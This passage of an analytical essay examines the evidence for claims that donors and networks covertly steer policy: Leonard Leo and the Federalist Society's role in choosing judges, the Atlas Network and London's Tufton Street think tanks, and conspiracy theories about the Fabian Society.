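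The Trust also sold Seid's company, Tripp Lite, too late for the proceeds to have paid for the confirmations of Trump's three first-term justices. The Senate had confirmed Barrett, the last of the three, five months before the sale. The proceeds may pay for later confirmations, as the Trust still held about $990 million in 2024.

Leo defended the gift by saying it was "high time" for conservatives to match George Soros and other wealthy donors on the left. That answers the complaint that his side has an unfair advantage, but Seid's anonymity is just as much of a problem if liberal donors are anonymous too.

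### The "captured courts" argument

Senate Democrats had already made the fullest version of the accusation in May 2020, in a 54-page report, *Captured Courts*. Debbie Stabenow, Chuck Schumer and Sheldon Whitehouse released it as the fight for control of the Senate intensified (Roll Call, 2020). Whitehouse, a senator from Rhode Island, has pressed the case in speeches and in a 2022 book, *The Scheme*.

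Critics argue that rich donors give anonymously to groups around Leo, which pick reliable lawyers through the Federalist Society and pay for campaigns to get them confirmed as judges. In their account, the judges then make rulings that deliver policies the donors want but Congress would not pass. At a House hearing in September 2020, Whitehouse gave *Shelby County v. Holder* as an example, according to Courthouse News. That 2013 decision disabled a key part of the Voting Rights Act.

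Donors certainly funded confirmation campaigns. Whitehouse cited one anonymous donor who gave the Judicial Crisis Network $17.9 million during a confirmation fight. The best argument for disclosure is that nobody outside the group knows who the donor was, or can check whether they had business before the Supreme Court.

The larger totals are less useful. The $250 million figure comes from a 2019 Washington Post investigation. The Post drew on research that was supported by the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, according to the society's *Dark Money and the Courts*. A later summary, Senate Democrats' *Captured Courts* (2021), raised the figure to between $250 million and $400 million. But the Post had counted all the money taken in by a set of Leo's nonprofits, which also worked on other causes.

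Scott Walter, who runs the conservative Capital Research Center, told senators in 2021 that the report barely admitted that Democrats use undisclosed money too. In testimony published by his center, he argued that people with such funding fight for and against every nominee. He is right about this, and it weakens the Democrats' claim that the practice began as a Republican device. But it doesn't help a litigant who wants to know whether the other side's backer paid to get the judge confirmed. Lisa Graves, who testified against Leo's network, said the disclosure rules she wanted would apply to groups on every side.

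Showing that the campaigns won the confirmations is much harder. The released email named ten states, including Stabenow's Michigan, where allies would press Democratic senators facing re-election in 2018. Three of those ten senators voted for Gorsuch in 2017, and one voted for Kavanaugh the next year. No Democrat voted for Barrett. Republicans could have confirmed all three without Democratic votes, because in 2017 they had abolished the rule that let a minority block a Supreme Court nominee. The advertising may have kept wavering Republicans voting with their party, or helped Republicans refuse a hearing to Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, in 2016. Party control is enough to explain most of the results, though vote counts cannot rule out these effects.

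*Going Nuclear* (Bird and McGee, 2023) directly tested whether ties to the Society affected a nominee's chance of confirmation. Before 2017 affiliation made almost no difference. Afterwards it raised the chance by roughly 20%, according to the summary in *Actors in the Judicial Process*, a textbook. Once a party needs only its own votes, a credential that reassures its own senators becomes more valuable. But the study measured affiliation, not advertising, so it is evidence for the influence of the Society's network and provides little evidence of what the donors' money bought.

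As evidence that the choice of judges shaped rulings, Senate Democrats counted more than 80 Supreme Court decisions that they called partisan. Such a list leaves out the donors' losses. For example, ProPublica found that Leo's network had funded groups that wanted the Court to give state legislatures unreviewable control of federal elections. The Court refused in 2023 by six votes to three, with Kavanaugh and Barrett in the majority. In Law360's *How The Federalist Society Conquered The Mainstream*, the political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky, who has written a book on the Society, said that on religion the Court had moved to the right but stopped well short of what some patrons wanted.

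On other questions the network got what it hoped for. All three justices Leo helped Trump choose voted in 2022 to end the constitutional right to abortion. No donor needed to contact them, because Trump's advisers looked for originalists, who read the Constitution according to its meaning when it was adopted, and many originalists had said for decades that it contains no such right. The network's most likely effect was to make Republican choices more dependable. Conservatives were determined to avoid another justice like David Souter, whom George H. W. Bush appointed in 1990 and who then sided with the liberals.

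That is considerable influence, but it works through beliefs the judges already held. *Captured Courts* contains no evidence that the judges put the donors' interests ahead of their own reading of the law. When the Republican congressman Jim Jordan asked Hollis-Brusky at the 2020 hearing whether conservatives had captured the courts, she declined to take a position. But she said the "appearance of capture is certainly reasonable" given the Society's large role in nominations, Courthouse News reported.

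The Society answers that it takes no positions and exists to host debate. Shapiro, in *The state of the conservative legal movement is strong*, calls it "a debating and networking society housed under a big tent". This fairly describes its events, where liberals regularly speak. Hermandorfer told senators the Society had been a wonderful place to meet lawyers and discuss issues. But its reply is a weaker answer to the charge about selection, since networking filled the shortlists and the Society's best-known officer helped write them.

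### The draft ethics advice and the subpoena

In January 2020 the committee that advises federal judges on ethics circulated a draft opinion that judges should not belong to the Federalist Society or its liberal counterpart, the American Constitution Society. The committee reasoned that the public could take membership as a sign of political commitment. Under the draft, judges could still speak at both groups' events and remain in the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers.

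More than 200 judges, most of them Republican appointees, signed a letter of protest that March. They pointed out that the bar association lobbies and takes public positions, including on abortion, while the Society takes no public positions. The exception for the bar association was the draft's weakest point, because the committee wanted to protect the appearance of neutrality but had exempted the body with the most published opinions. In July the committee abandoned the draft and left the decision to each judge.

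A congressional inquiry also stalled. In 2023 ProPublica reported that rich conservatives had paid for justices' holidays, and that Leo had helped organise a fishing trip that Alito took in 2008. The Democrats who then ran the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Leo about his dealings with the justices. He declined to answer, and in November they voted to authorise a subpoena after Republicans walked out of the meeting. The chairman, Dick Durbin, issued it in April 2024. Leo refused to comply, calling the subpoena unlawful and an attempt to silence political opponents.

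The Democrats needed a vote of the full Senate to enforce the subpoena in court. Republicans had the numbers to block such a vote, and the Democrats never held one. The inquiry therefore ended without Leo's documents, and his refusal is not evidence of what they contain. Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026 (Birle, 2026, *Trump's window for judicial nomination narrows after Democrats retake Senate*), so the committee could try again in 2027.

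### Trump's break with Leo

Trump and Leo reportedly fell out in 2020. Trump complained in private that his own justices wanted to seem independent of him, according to the ABA Journal. The quarrel became public in May 2025, when three judges on the Court of International Trade, one of them his own appointee, struck down most of his tariffs. The New York Times' *Trump, Bashing the Federalist Society, Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (2025) reported that Trump wrote that the Society had given him "bad advice" on nominees. In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* (2025), he described the Society as "under the thumb" of Leo, whom he called a "sleazebag".

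Trump returned to the subject in February 2026, in a post that Raw Story reproduced. He wrote that Leo "goes around telling everyone how he has the Legal System RIGGED" and said that somebody should look into it, but offered no evidence. Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, wrote that Trump's real complaint seemed to be that Leo had not rigged it. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariff policy the same month, and by March he was attacking the conservative justices who had joined the ruling, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

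Trump and Whitehouse both credit Leo with power over judges, although Trump is angry that the judges don't do as he wants. The tariff rulings are good evidence that the judges don't take orders from the president who appointed them, but weaker evidence against Whitehouse's accusation, because many of the business owners and libertarians who fund conservative legal groups dislike tariffs.

By 2026 the choice of judges had moved inside the White House, where the counsel, David Warrington, and his office run the process. Trump takes a closer interest than he did in his first term. Outside voices include Mike Davis, who founded the Article III Project, and people at America First Legal, which the Trump aide Stephen Miller started. Leo has no part in the process. Trump has also named several of his personal lawyers to appeals courts, beginning with Emil Bove. Fragoso said in Bloomberg Government's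 *Trump Chooses His Personal Lawyers for Federal Appeals Courts* that the president probably considers lawyers who stood by him more reliable.

Yet the nominees have hardly changed. According to The Gavel, every appeals court judge confirmed in the second term by May 2026, except Bove, had appeared at a Society event. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Examiner that about 80% of the nominees would have fitted in during the first term. Conservatives had predicted this when Trump first attacked Leo, warning in NOTUS's *Can Trump Usurp the Federalist Society?* that he had no other infrastructure to draw on. Leo's removal mostly did not produce a different kind of judge, as it should have if he had been choosing judges against the president's wishes. This suggests that the Society's influence comes from the thousands of lawyers who passed through it and depends little on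 one organiser or his donors.

The Senate approved 26 lifetime judges in 2025, compared with 40 in President Biden's first year (Roll Call, *Trump's 2025 saw 26 lifetime judicial nominees approved*, 2025). Global Rift attributes the slower pace mainly to a shortage of retirements. The pace picked up after the midterm defeat. McNeil's *Leave no nominee behind* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 three senior White House officials wrote to Republican senators asking them to "confirm all judges" before the Democrats take over on 3 January.

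## Think tanks presented as independent voices: Atlas Network and Tufton Street

The Federalist Society puts its name on its events, and judicial nominees list their membership on a Senate form. The Atlas Network is harder to see because its partners work under hundreds of different names. A newspaper reader who sees three of them agree may assume they reached the same view independently. Critics accuse the network of false independence, meaning that it relies on this mistake. They have made this accusation most forcefully against a group of London think tanks, but also in Latin America, Australia and New Zealand.

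### What Atlas gives its partners

Atlas teaches people to run think tanks. Its courses cover fundraising, marketing and management, and 1,012 people took its training in 2024, according to Atlas Network's *2024 Annual Impact Report*. That year it also gave more than $11 million in grants to organisations working in 94 countries. It awards prizes, runs contests in which partners pitch projects, and holds regional "Liberty Forums" where partners meet.

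Atlas's partners are separate organisations. Activism Research Hub (2026), an Australian group critical of Atlas, acknowledges in *What is the Atlas Network doing in Australia?* that they share a commitment to free markets and small government, and that Atlas has no formal ownership or control of them. Atlas can refuse a grant, but that gives it little influence over a partner with other donors. The partners also disagree on large questions, which they presumably would not do if Atlas gave them orders. When the political scientist Srdjan Vucetic examined 52 of them in 2024, he found that some were ready to confront nationalist and authoritarian movements, while others saw those movements as a chance to advance free-market causes.

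Atlas took in $24.3 million in 2024 and spent about $25 million. If it had divided its grants equally among its 581 partners, each would have received about $19,000. That is less than 1% of what the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) spends in a year, though it would pay for much more at a new think tank in a poor country. Barre Seid's gift to the Marble Freedom Trust would have covered Atlas's spending at its 2024 level for more than 60 years.

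People on both sides credit this modest sum with enormous effects. The academic Karin Fischer wrote in 2018 that the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company, "follows exactly Atlas' policy recommendations". In 1994 the Conservative politician Oliver Letwin credited the IEA and its "clones" with the rise of Margaret Thatcher, quite possibly that of Ronald Reagan, and so with the collapse of the Soviet economy. Fischer infers influence from the similarity between the index and Atlas's recommendations, while Letwin infers it from the order of events. Small budgets can have large effects because ideas are cheap to spread, but neither argument shows that this budget had the effects claimed for it.

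Think tanks have a reason to encourage such talk, because donors like to hear about results. Dutta, Wilson and Walker (2026), three critics who worked through Atlas's archives, report in *A Technique for Getting Academics to Say It* that Atlas told its donors a small amount of money could change the whole national conversation in New Zealand.

### Several experts, one message

Support from three economists is better evidence for a tax cut than support from one, provided they reached their views separately. If they work for groups that share an office, a donor and a set of talking points, the second and third economists' support adds little, but a listener who doesn't know about the connection can't allow for that. Listeners can be misled this way even if nobody lies, since each group can truthfully call itself a separate body.

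Some founders cared a good deal about looking impartial. Oliver Smedley, who set up the IEA with Antony Fisher in 1955, wrote to Fisher that its literature must give no hint of political bias, and that the first draft of its aims was therefore in "rather cagey terms". In 1976 an Australian company chairman, John Bonython, wrote to a wealthy American that Fisher had a technique for getting academics to put their own names to "what business cannot say for itself". Dutta and colleagues base their whole paper on this letter. It is strong evidence of what one businessman hoped to get for his money, but the academics may well have believed what they wrote.

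Several of the free-market and pro-Brexit groups that critics call "Tufton Street" have had offices at number 55. The best evidence of how they worked together comes from Shahmir Sanni, a volunteer in the 2016 Brexit referendum who later worked for the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes. In 2018 he went public with evidence that Vote Leave, the official Brexit campaign, had broken spending limits by working jointly with a youth group called BeLeave. The Alliance sacked him, and he sued for unfair dismissal. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission found that the two campaigns had committed "serious breaches" of the law.

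His claim named nine organisations, including the TaxPayers' Alliance, the IEA, the Adam Smith Institute, the Centre for Policy Studies and the Global Warming Policy Foundation, which campaigns against climate policies. He alleged that they met regularly at 55 Tufton Street to agree on "a single set of right-wing talking points" about news such as a Labour announcement or a turn in the Brexit talks, according to DeSmog's *Whistleblower Accuses Nine Organisations of Colluding over Hard Brexit* (2018). He said he had applied to be deputy editor of Brexit Central, a news site, and that two of its editors, Jonathan Isaby and Matthew Elliott, interviewed him. He instead got a job at the Alliance, where neither man officially worked at the time.

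In November 2018 the Alliance gave up the case. Civil Society's *Shadow chancellor calls for investigation into charity think tanks’ funding* (2018) reports that the Alliance did not contest that it belonged to a network that met every Tuesday to "co-ordinate public messaging" and so win more coverage than one organisation could. Some press reports treated this as a confession by the whole network.

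The concession amounted to much less than that. BBC's *Lobby group admits unlawful whistleblower dismissal* reports that the Alliance said it had conceded on "pragmatic grounds", and that its chief executive, John O'Connell, denied accepting everything in Sanni's claim. The case ended before the two sides exchanged documents or witness statements, and the Alliance could not concede anything on behalf of the other eight organisations. Sanni's lawyers had said they would demand the nine groups' communications if the case went on, so the concession also kept those private. Chris Milsom, a barrister who specialises in whistleblowing cases, thought the Alliance probably wanted to avoid revealing its funders in court, which is plausible but a guess.

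Isaby confirmed part of the story. He told the BBC that he chaired a monthly Tuesday meeting where 40 to 100 people on the centre-right advertised their recent work and upcoming events, and that nobody there had ever discussed Sanni. Both men say that people from these circles met regularly and shared their plans, but they disagree about how often they met and whether they agreed there on what to say publicly. Campaigners of every kind hold meetings like the one Isaby described. The job interview is harder to explain as ordinary campaigning, because it suggests that supposedly separate organisations recruited for one another.

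The groups also draw on a small circle of donors. Geoghegan and Amin (2024), in *Who funds you?*, used charity accounts to trace £6.85 million that seven Conservative donors had given to Tufton Street think tanks since 2019. The total excludes donors who do not appear in those accounts. The IEA, for instance, lets its donors decide whether to make their gifts public.

### The Institute of Economic Affairs and its regulator

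In July 2018 Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, revealed that the IEA's director, Mark Littlewood, had offered an undercover reporter introductions to ministers. The reporter was posing as the agent of a possible American donor. Littlewood also said that the IEA was in "the Brexit influencing game" and that donors could shape the "substantial content" of reports. The same month it emerged that a group representing Jersey's finance industry had partly funded an IEA report defending tax havens.

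The IEA denied breaking charity law and said that money never influenced its conclusions, though donors could fund it because they already expected conclusions they liked. The official who keeps Britain's register of consultant lobbyists also looked into the recordings and decided in 2019 that the IEA did not meet the legal definition of a consultant lobbyist.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a case on the IEA's political independence. That September the IEA published *Plan A+*, a report on trade after Brexit, and launched it with the leading Brexit supporters David Davis and Jacob Rees-Mogg. The Commission made the IEA withdraw the report in November. In February 2019 it issued an official warning that the report and launch had broken charity law and amounted to "misconduct and mismanagement" by the trustees, according to City A.M.'s *Charity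 Commission issues official warning to IEA over legal breaches*.

The Commission withdrew the warning in June because the IEA had taken steps to put things right. The IEA's chairman, Neil Record, said he was delighted, but the Commission's spokeswoman repeated that the report had "crossed the line" and breached the law, according to Civil Society's *Official warning to Institute of Economic Affairs is withdrawn by Charity Commission* (2019).

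Record had earlier complained that the warning had worrying implications for every think tank registered as an educational charity, and he had a point. Under the Commission's guidance, information meant to persuade people of specific conclusions is not education, and few think tanks, whatever their politics, could honestly deny wanting to persuade.

The IEA came under fresh scrutiny after the "mini-budget" of September 2022, in which Liz Truss's new government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The pound fell, borrowing costs jumped, and Truss resigned within weeks. She had spoken at the launch of an IEA offshoot in 2018. As prime minister she employed Ruth Porter, a former communications director of the IEA, and Matthew Sinclair, a former head of the TaxPayers' Alliance. Geoghegan (2026) recalls in *US funding for ‘Tufton Street’ think tanks up 29%* that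 admirers praised the IEA for "incubating" her.

Those ties are good evidence that the network supplied Truss's government with people, and perhaps confidence. It is less clear whether it supplied the policy, because she had believed in lower taxes for years and picked advisers who agreed with her. An IEA spokesperson later told Geoghegan that the budget "did not consider the full plan suggested", although Littlewood had welcomed it on the day.

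In March 2024 the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, complained to the Commission on behalf of politicians from several parties and a former Commission board member. According to the group, the Commission rejected the complaint within 12 days, then opened a case in May 2025 after the group threatened legal action. The case examined perceptions of political bias, secrecy about funding and policy positions fixed in advance.

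Both sides claimed victory when the case closed that November. In "Charity Commission clears IEA, again" (2025), the IEA said that the regulator had found no wrongdoing and that this was the seventh time since 1984 that activists had tried and failed to end its charitable status. Jolyon Maugham, who runs the Good Law Project, replied that the regulator "doesn't issue formal advice and guidance where none is needed", according to Civil Society's *Regulator issues guidance to think tank and closes case* (2025).

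The Charity Commission's closing letter (2025) is more favourable to the IEA than Maughan allowed, but it does not clear the institute. The Commission recorded no breach of the law and credited the leaders who took over in 2023 with pushing for openness and neutrality. But it also wrote that the IEA "needs now to deliver on its plans", promised to keep monitoring it, and gave the trustees formal advice that could count against them if they ignored it.

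In the same week, the IEA appointed David Frost, a Conservative peer and former Brexit negotiator, as director general. Daniel Hannan, another Conservative peer and a veteran Brexit campaigner, succeeded him in June 2026. A charity is allowed to employ party politicians, but the IEA will find it harder to look neutral with one in charge.

The IEA's income in Britain has fallen since Truss left office, while its American fundraising arm took in $439,000 in 2025, up from $169,000 the year before. Geoghegan found that the American arms of four British think tanks raised a total of $1.38 million, a rise of almost 30%, though they had raised $1.71 million in 2023. He also calculated that the groups' donors and the trustees of their American arms had given $28 million to US politics since November 2024, nearly all of it to Republicans. More than half of that came from the American subsidiary of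 British American Tobacco, which has many interests of its own in Washington. The IEA said it was not responsible for its donors' actions.

### Latin America

The journalist Lee Fang extended the accusation to Latin America in an August 2017 report in the Intercept. He had attended Atlas's Liberty Forum in Buenos Aires and described think tanks and activists across the region that Atlas had funded or trained. Some had joined the protests in Brazil that preceded President Dilma Rousseff's removal in 2016. Fang also reported that some partners had received money from the US State Department and the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds. Atlas says it accepts no government money, but that policy doesn't bind its partners.

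The training and the contacts are well documented, but they do not by themselves show that Atlas brought down a government. Brazil was in a deep recession and a vast corruption scandal, and millions of people had their own reasons to march. Alejandro Chafuen, then Atlas's president, told Fang that a crisis had created a demand for change and that Atlas had trained people ready to push for certain policies. He claimed credit for preparing people for the crisis but not for causing it. Atlas describes itself as non-partisan and says it trains local think tanks without taking part in campaigns or elections.

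The evidence about tobacco is stronger because it traces money through to publications. Smith, Thompson and Lee found in the *International Journal of Health Planning and Management* that Atlas had passed funding from tobacco corporations to think tanks, which then produced material supporting the industry's positions. Researchers at the University of Bath concluded that Atlas had apparently helped the industry resist tobacco controls in Latin America in the 1990s. The Guardian later found that more than a fifth of Atlas partners had either opposed tobacco controls or taken tobacco donations. That count is less useful because a libertarian think tank could oppose the controls without taking tobacco money.

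### Australia's Voice referendum

In October 2023, about 60% of Australian voters rejected the Voice, a proposed Indigenous body that would advise parliament and government. Jeremy Walker, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney and one of the three critics who later worked through the Atlas archives, argued that Atlas's Australian partners had run a "fossil fuelled" campaign against the Voice. He thought they feared, among other things, that a stronger Indigenous voice would obstruct coal, oil and gas projects.

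Atlas partners did take part in the argument. Two of the best-known opponents of the Voice, Warren Mundine and Senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, had held posts at the Centre for Independent Studies, an Atlas partner in Sydney. But Walker's account of the motive depends on who paid, and Activism Research Hub had to give up trying to trace the funding because Australian think tanks need not disclose their donors. Fossil-fuel companies could have paid for some of the campaign without outsiders knowing. That possibility is a good argument for disclosure, but it isn't evidence that they paid. The referendum's defeat also has a simpler explanation. The main opposition party was against the Voice, and no Australian referendum has passed without the support of both major parties.

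Atlas told the New Republic in 2023 that it had no partnerships with oil and gas companies and had taken no money from them for nearly 15 years. It said again in 2025 that extractive industries do not fund it. These statements do not rule out earlier gifts, and DeSmog has reported from internal documents that Exxon once paid for Atlas work intended to stir up diplomatic tension before climate summits. Tom Palmer, an Atlas vice president, rejects the label "pro-corporate" because he sees favouring markets as different from favouring business. Ilya Somin made a similar argument in defence of the Kochs.

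### New Zealand

New Zealanders began arguing about Atlas in 2024, soon after a right-wing coalition took office. ACT, a small free-market party in the coalition, wanted to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori leaders and the British Crown. Critics pointed out that ACT's leader, David Seymour, had once worked for an Atlas partner in Canada. The father of Debbi Gibbs, Atlas's chair at the time, had also helped found ACT.

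Dutta and colleagues examined archives that go back much further. From 1981, Fisher wrote letters looking for a New Zealand businessman with money and an academic with credentials. Greg Lindsay, who ran a think tank in Australia, offered to run a New Zealand think tank as a branch of his own. Fisher objected that critics would be "that much more effective" if they could argue that the ideas came from Australia. In 1985, Atlas held a workshop in Sydney with sessions on persuading legislators, placing opinion articles and supplying teachers with study materials. Within a year, two of the New Zealanders who attended had launched institutions at home.

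Fisher's objection is very clear evidence of false independence, since he wanted a local organisation partly because it would be harder to attack. The paper is less convincing when it credits the institutions founded in 1986 with writing three decades of economic policy. A Labour government, strongly encouraged by its own Treasury, had begun New Zealand's free-market reforms in 1984, before either institution existed.

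The Point's *Why the fifty-year history of Atlas Network’s ‘thinktank method’ in Aotearoa* (2026) goes further than the archive supports by drawing "a direct line" from Fisher's letters to Seymour's office. This treats a series of acquaintances as a chain of command. On the Treaty, the archive is even evidence against such a link. Dutta and colleagues found no mention of it in half a century of private correspondence about New Zealand, although local think tanks published on the subject in 1988, 1998 and 2009. The simplest reading is that New Zealanders took up that cause themselves.

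By the 2026 election, much of the argument concerned an Atlas partner, the New Zealand Taxpayers' Union. It commissioned polls, organised candidate debates that the *New Zealand Herald* streamed, and counted 2,467 media mentions in a year. Edwards (2026), in *The influence of the Taxpayers’ Union in the election*, objected that voters did not know who financed it. The Union was open about its politics, however. Its executive director, Jordan Williams, told supporters it would do everything in its power to keep Labour out of office. The *Herald* also labelled debate material as advertorial.

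On 22 September the investigative journalist Nicky Hager launched *Dirty Work*, a book about the Union based on nearly three years of conversations with people who had worked there. He told Manhire (2026), in *Nicky Hager and Dirty Work, 24 hours on*, that the Union was one of several groups with different names and more or less the same personnel, the same allegation Sanni had made in London. He also accused the Union of turning a 2023 dispute over water services into a campaign of fear about Māori.

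Hager had not asked his subjects for comment, because he feared they would try to stop publication, and Williams accused him of ignoring the most basic principles of fair journalism. David Farrar, who co-founded the Union, denied several claims in *Hager's work of fiction* (Farrar, 2026) and wrote that he had supported the water campaign only over accountability. Former staff are well placed to know what happened in their own office. But unlike Hager's earlier books on New Zealand politics, this one is not based on a cache of leaked messages, so outsiders have little to check the rival accounts against. Within two days, Labour and the Greens had pulled out of the Union's election debates, according to a headline in *The Post* reproduced in *The Stage They Refuse To Leave* (Jones, 2026).

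## Gradual reform recast as a secret plot: the Fabian Society

An insider had to describe how the groups around Tufton Street worked together, but the Fabian Society has said in print since the 1880s that it hopes to bring in socialism gradually by influencing people with power. People who believe that the Society secretly runs Britain can therefore quote its own publications. Many of the facts they cite are true, and a few are embarrassing.

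### Permeation in practice

Fabians joined other organisations and tried to get them to adopt Fabian proposals. Edward Pease's *The History of the Fabian Society* (1916) includes a note in which the playwright George Bernard Shaw describes doing this. Shaw walked into a Liberal association in St Pancras, which had about ten members, and demanded a seat on its executive. The astonished members elected him immediately. Sidney Webb, the Society's main policy thinker, gave him a list of resolutions, which Shaw put to a meeting of fewer than 20 people without reading most of them out. The meeting passed them unanimously. That night The Star, a London newspaper, received a report of an admirable speech that the local Liberal candidate was supposed to have made. According to Shaw, this launched the Newcastle Programme, the platform that the Liberal Party adopted in 1891.

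If Shaw's account is true, he and Webb manufactured opinion on a very small scale and fooled a newspaper. But Shaw loved a good story and may have exaggerated, and in any case ten people in St Pancras could not commit a national party to anything.

The leading Fabians disagreed about what permeation was for. Shaw wanted to lure radicals out of the Liberal Party and into a new workers' party, while Webb wanted to give expert advice to the political elite, according to *Varieties of Permeation*, a scholarly chapter on the two men. In November 1893 they jointly attacked the Liberal government in a magazine article that urged trade unions to raise £30,000 and run 50 candidates of their own. Pease, the Society's secretary for 25 years, wrote that simple permeation of the Liberals ended at that point.

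Later theorists could cite many other true facts. The Society was small, with 861 members in 1899 and 730 in 1904. Webb and his wife Beatrice lobbied ministers and officials over dinner at their London home. Fabians also sat in Parliament for rival parties, which looks to a suspicious reader like control of both sides. In December 1910, voters elected eight as Labour members and four as Liberals.

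The Society's behaviour during the Boer War is good evidence against such control. In 1900 its members voted by 259 to 217 against taking a public position on imperialism and the war. About 15 people then resigned together, including Ramsay MacDonald, the future Labour prime minister. The leaders could barely hold the Society together even by staying silent on the war, so they are very unlikely to have been giving orders to politicians in two parties.

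The society's symbols also encouraged suspicion. Its early emblem was a wolf in sheep's clothing. In 1910 Shaw designed a stained-glass window in the style of a Tudor family memorial. It shows him and Webb hammering the world into shape on an anvil beneath the wolf, while Pease works the bellows and the novelist H. G. Wells thumbs his nose at his colleagues. The Fabians were making fun of themselves, but viewers can easily miss this in a cropped photograph.

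### Hutchinson's money

The Fabians themselves quarrelled over a donor's intentions. Henry Hutchinson, a retired Derby solicitor who had paid for many of the Society's lectures outside London, died in 1894 and left most of his estate to five trustees, including his daughter, Webb and Pease. Sue Donnelly, an archivist at the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes the will, which directed them to spend the money within ten years on "the propaganda and other purposes of the said Society and its Socialism" and also let them advance the Society's objects in any way they thought advisable.

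Pease put the sum at between £9,000 and £10,000, but a history of the Society reproduced on the *Fabian Society* page of LittleSis, a database of powerful people, gives £20,000. The higher figure is close to the first estimate of the whole estate, before the family received its share.

Webb wanted to use most of the money to found a school of economics, "slowly and quietly", as Beatrice wrote in her diary. Two members of the Society's executive, Sydney Olivier and Hubert Bland, objected. According to Donnelly, Shaw thought Hutchinson had "left his money for Red propaganda by Red vans". When Webb offered the Society part of the money for lectures, Shaw warned Beatrice that it looked like a bribe, and that the executive would seem to be letting Webb commit "an atrocious malversation", or misuse of trust money, with the rest. MacDonald, whom the trustees employed as a lecturer, objected to what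 Beatrice called "diverting 'socialist funds' to education" (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Ramsay MacDonald*).

The trustees consulted R. B. Haldane, a barrister and Liberal politician. He advised that they did not need the Society's permission as long as they pursued its aims, and that teaching economics was a proper use of the fund. In February 1895 they agreed to spend £500 on starting the LSE as an experiment and £150 on Fabian lectures. In May a London County Council board chaired by Webb gave the new school another £500, and the council's grant became the school's largest source of income in its early years. Webb's role in the grant was a plain conflict of interest by modern standards, and it is more troubling than his use of the bequest.

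The will was broad enough to permit the school, although the man who made it had paid for lecture tours and probably expected more of them. Whether the LSE was a front for socialism is a separate question. Webb said he wanted it to teach economics on "more modern and more socialist lines", according to Spartacus Educational's *London School of Economics*. Pease wrote that the trustees kept no special control and wanted the best science taught even if it discredited their theories. He was defending his own conduct, but the school's later history supports him. Hayek taught there from 1931 to 1950 and was still on its staff when he wrote the essay that free-market networks took as their guide.

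### Wells and the cellar

In February 1906 Wells told a members' meeting in his paper "Faults of the Fabian" that the Society was too small and needlessly poor. He called it "still half a drawing-room society" and mocked its basement office. He asked his listeners to go out into the Strand and compare the buildings and crowds with the little stall of tracts that was supposed to change that world. He disliked the Society's self-effacing, indirect methods and argued that the only way to get socialism was to make more socialists. He thought that with £1,000 a year and more staff, the Society could grow to nearly 10,000 members within a year or so.

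Pease, one of the leaders Wells was challenging, described the dispute as a contest over who would run the Society. Wells lost and left in 1908. He had blamed the Society's small membership and indirect methods for how little it achieved. Later theorists noticed the same features but took them as signs of great power.

Marxists were harsher. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1892 that the Fabians worked by "money, intrigues, careerism". World Socialist Movement's *The Fabian Society again* quotes the passage with approval. Engels was accusing the Fabians of seeking jobs from the Liberals, not of controlling the government.

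### *Fabian Freeway*

After the First World War, far-right writers claimed that the Fabians were part of much larger plots. Nesta Webster, a British author who blamed secret societies and Jews for revolutions, included them in *The Socialist Network* (1926). In 1964 Eric Butler, founder of the Australian League of Rights, a far-right group that spread antisemitic theories, published a booklet presenting Fabian socialism as an aid to communism.

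The most detailed American version of this accusation was Rose Martin's *Fabian Freeway* (1966), which traced the growth of the US government to the London society. Its publisher, Western Islands, was an arm of the John Birch Society, which Robert Welch had founded in 1958 to fight a communist conspiracy that he believed had penetrated the federal government.

Martin starts from meetings and memberships that anyone could check. In a chapter that a blogger reposted as *chapter 4 chosen instrument* (2013), she lists distinguished Fabians by profession, including scientists, Oxford dons and poets. For military opinion, she names Basil Liddell Hart, a former military correspondent of The Times, and mentions that he had addressed official Fabian gatherings. Those speeches show only that he was willing to talk to the Society's members, just as a liberal can debate at a Federalist Society event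 without working for conservatives.

Martin then points to shared membership, writing that by September 1961 at least 36 high officials in President Kennedy's administration had belonged to Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The number may well be right, but this was a separate American organisation, whose founders had excluded communists. She links it to the Fabian Society in London by calling it "Anglo-Fabian-inspired". Many American liberals had read Fabian books, but that did not mean they took orders from the Society.

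The last step is to infer that these officials were carrying out a common plan. Martin describes "Fabian-inspired officials" who could not get socialism through Congress and so relied on judges and executive decrees. To support this, she needed evidence of an instruction, or of a decision that an official would not have made without the Fabian connection. She instead cites the growth of the federal workforce from about 605,000 civilians in 1932 to 2.5 million in 1962, which she says "further veiled" the progress of Fabianism. Most of those people worked for the armed services or the Post Office. She also attributes many public officials' confusion about what was happening to deliberate concealment. Her argument therefore treats the lack of a known order as evidence for the plan and leaves officials unable to rebut it by denying involvement.

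The John Birch Society still promotes the book. Its magazine, The New American, which has also reused reporting on AI policy staff, reviewed it alongside George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in *A Tale of Two Warnings*. The reviewer argued that the US income tax and the Federal Reserve fulfil demands in the *Communist Manifesto*, inferring influence from a resemblance, as Karin Fischer did with Atlas and the World Bank. In July 2026 the society had a stall at a London conference organised by Liz Truss, according to *Letting the far right one in* (Aaronovitch, 2026).

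### Publications as confessions

The Society was very open about its plans. In 1896 it published a summary of its election tactics, which said the Society "loses no opportunity of influencing elections". When Shaw drafted its manifesto on the empire in 1900, every member received a proof, and 134 sent back corrections or criticisms.

This openness did not protect the Society, because theorists read its publications as confessions. *Fabian Society* (2025), an anonymous blog post, described the wolf emblem and concluded, "They told us exactly who they were from day one." It also called Shaw's window a masterpiece that the Fabians "left in plain sight" at the LSE. The window actually hung for years in a house in Surrey, until thieves took it in 1978. It reappeared at an auction house in 2005, and Tony Blair, then prime minister, presided over its unveiling at the LSE the next year.

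If people find a group suspicious whether it hides its plans or flaunts them, they cannot use its secrecy or openness to judge whether there is a plot.

### The Epping ruling and its aftermath

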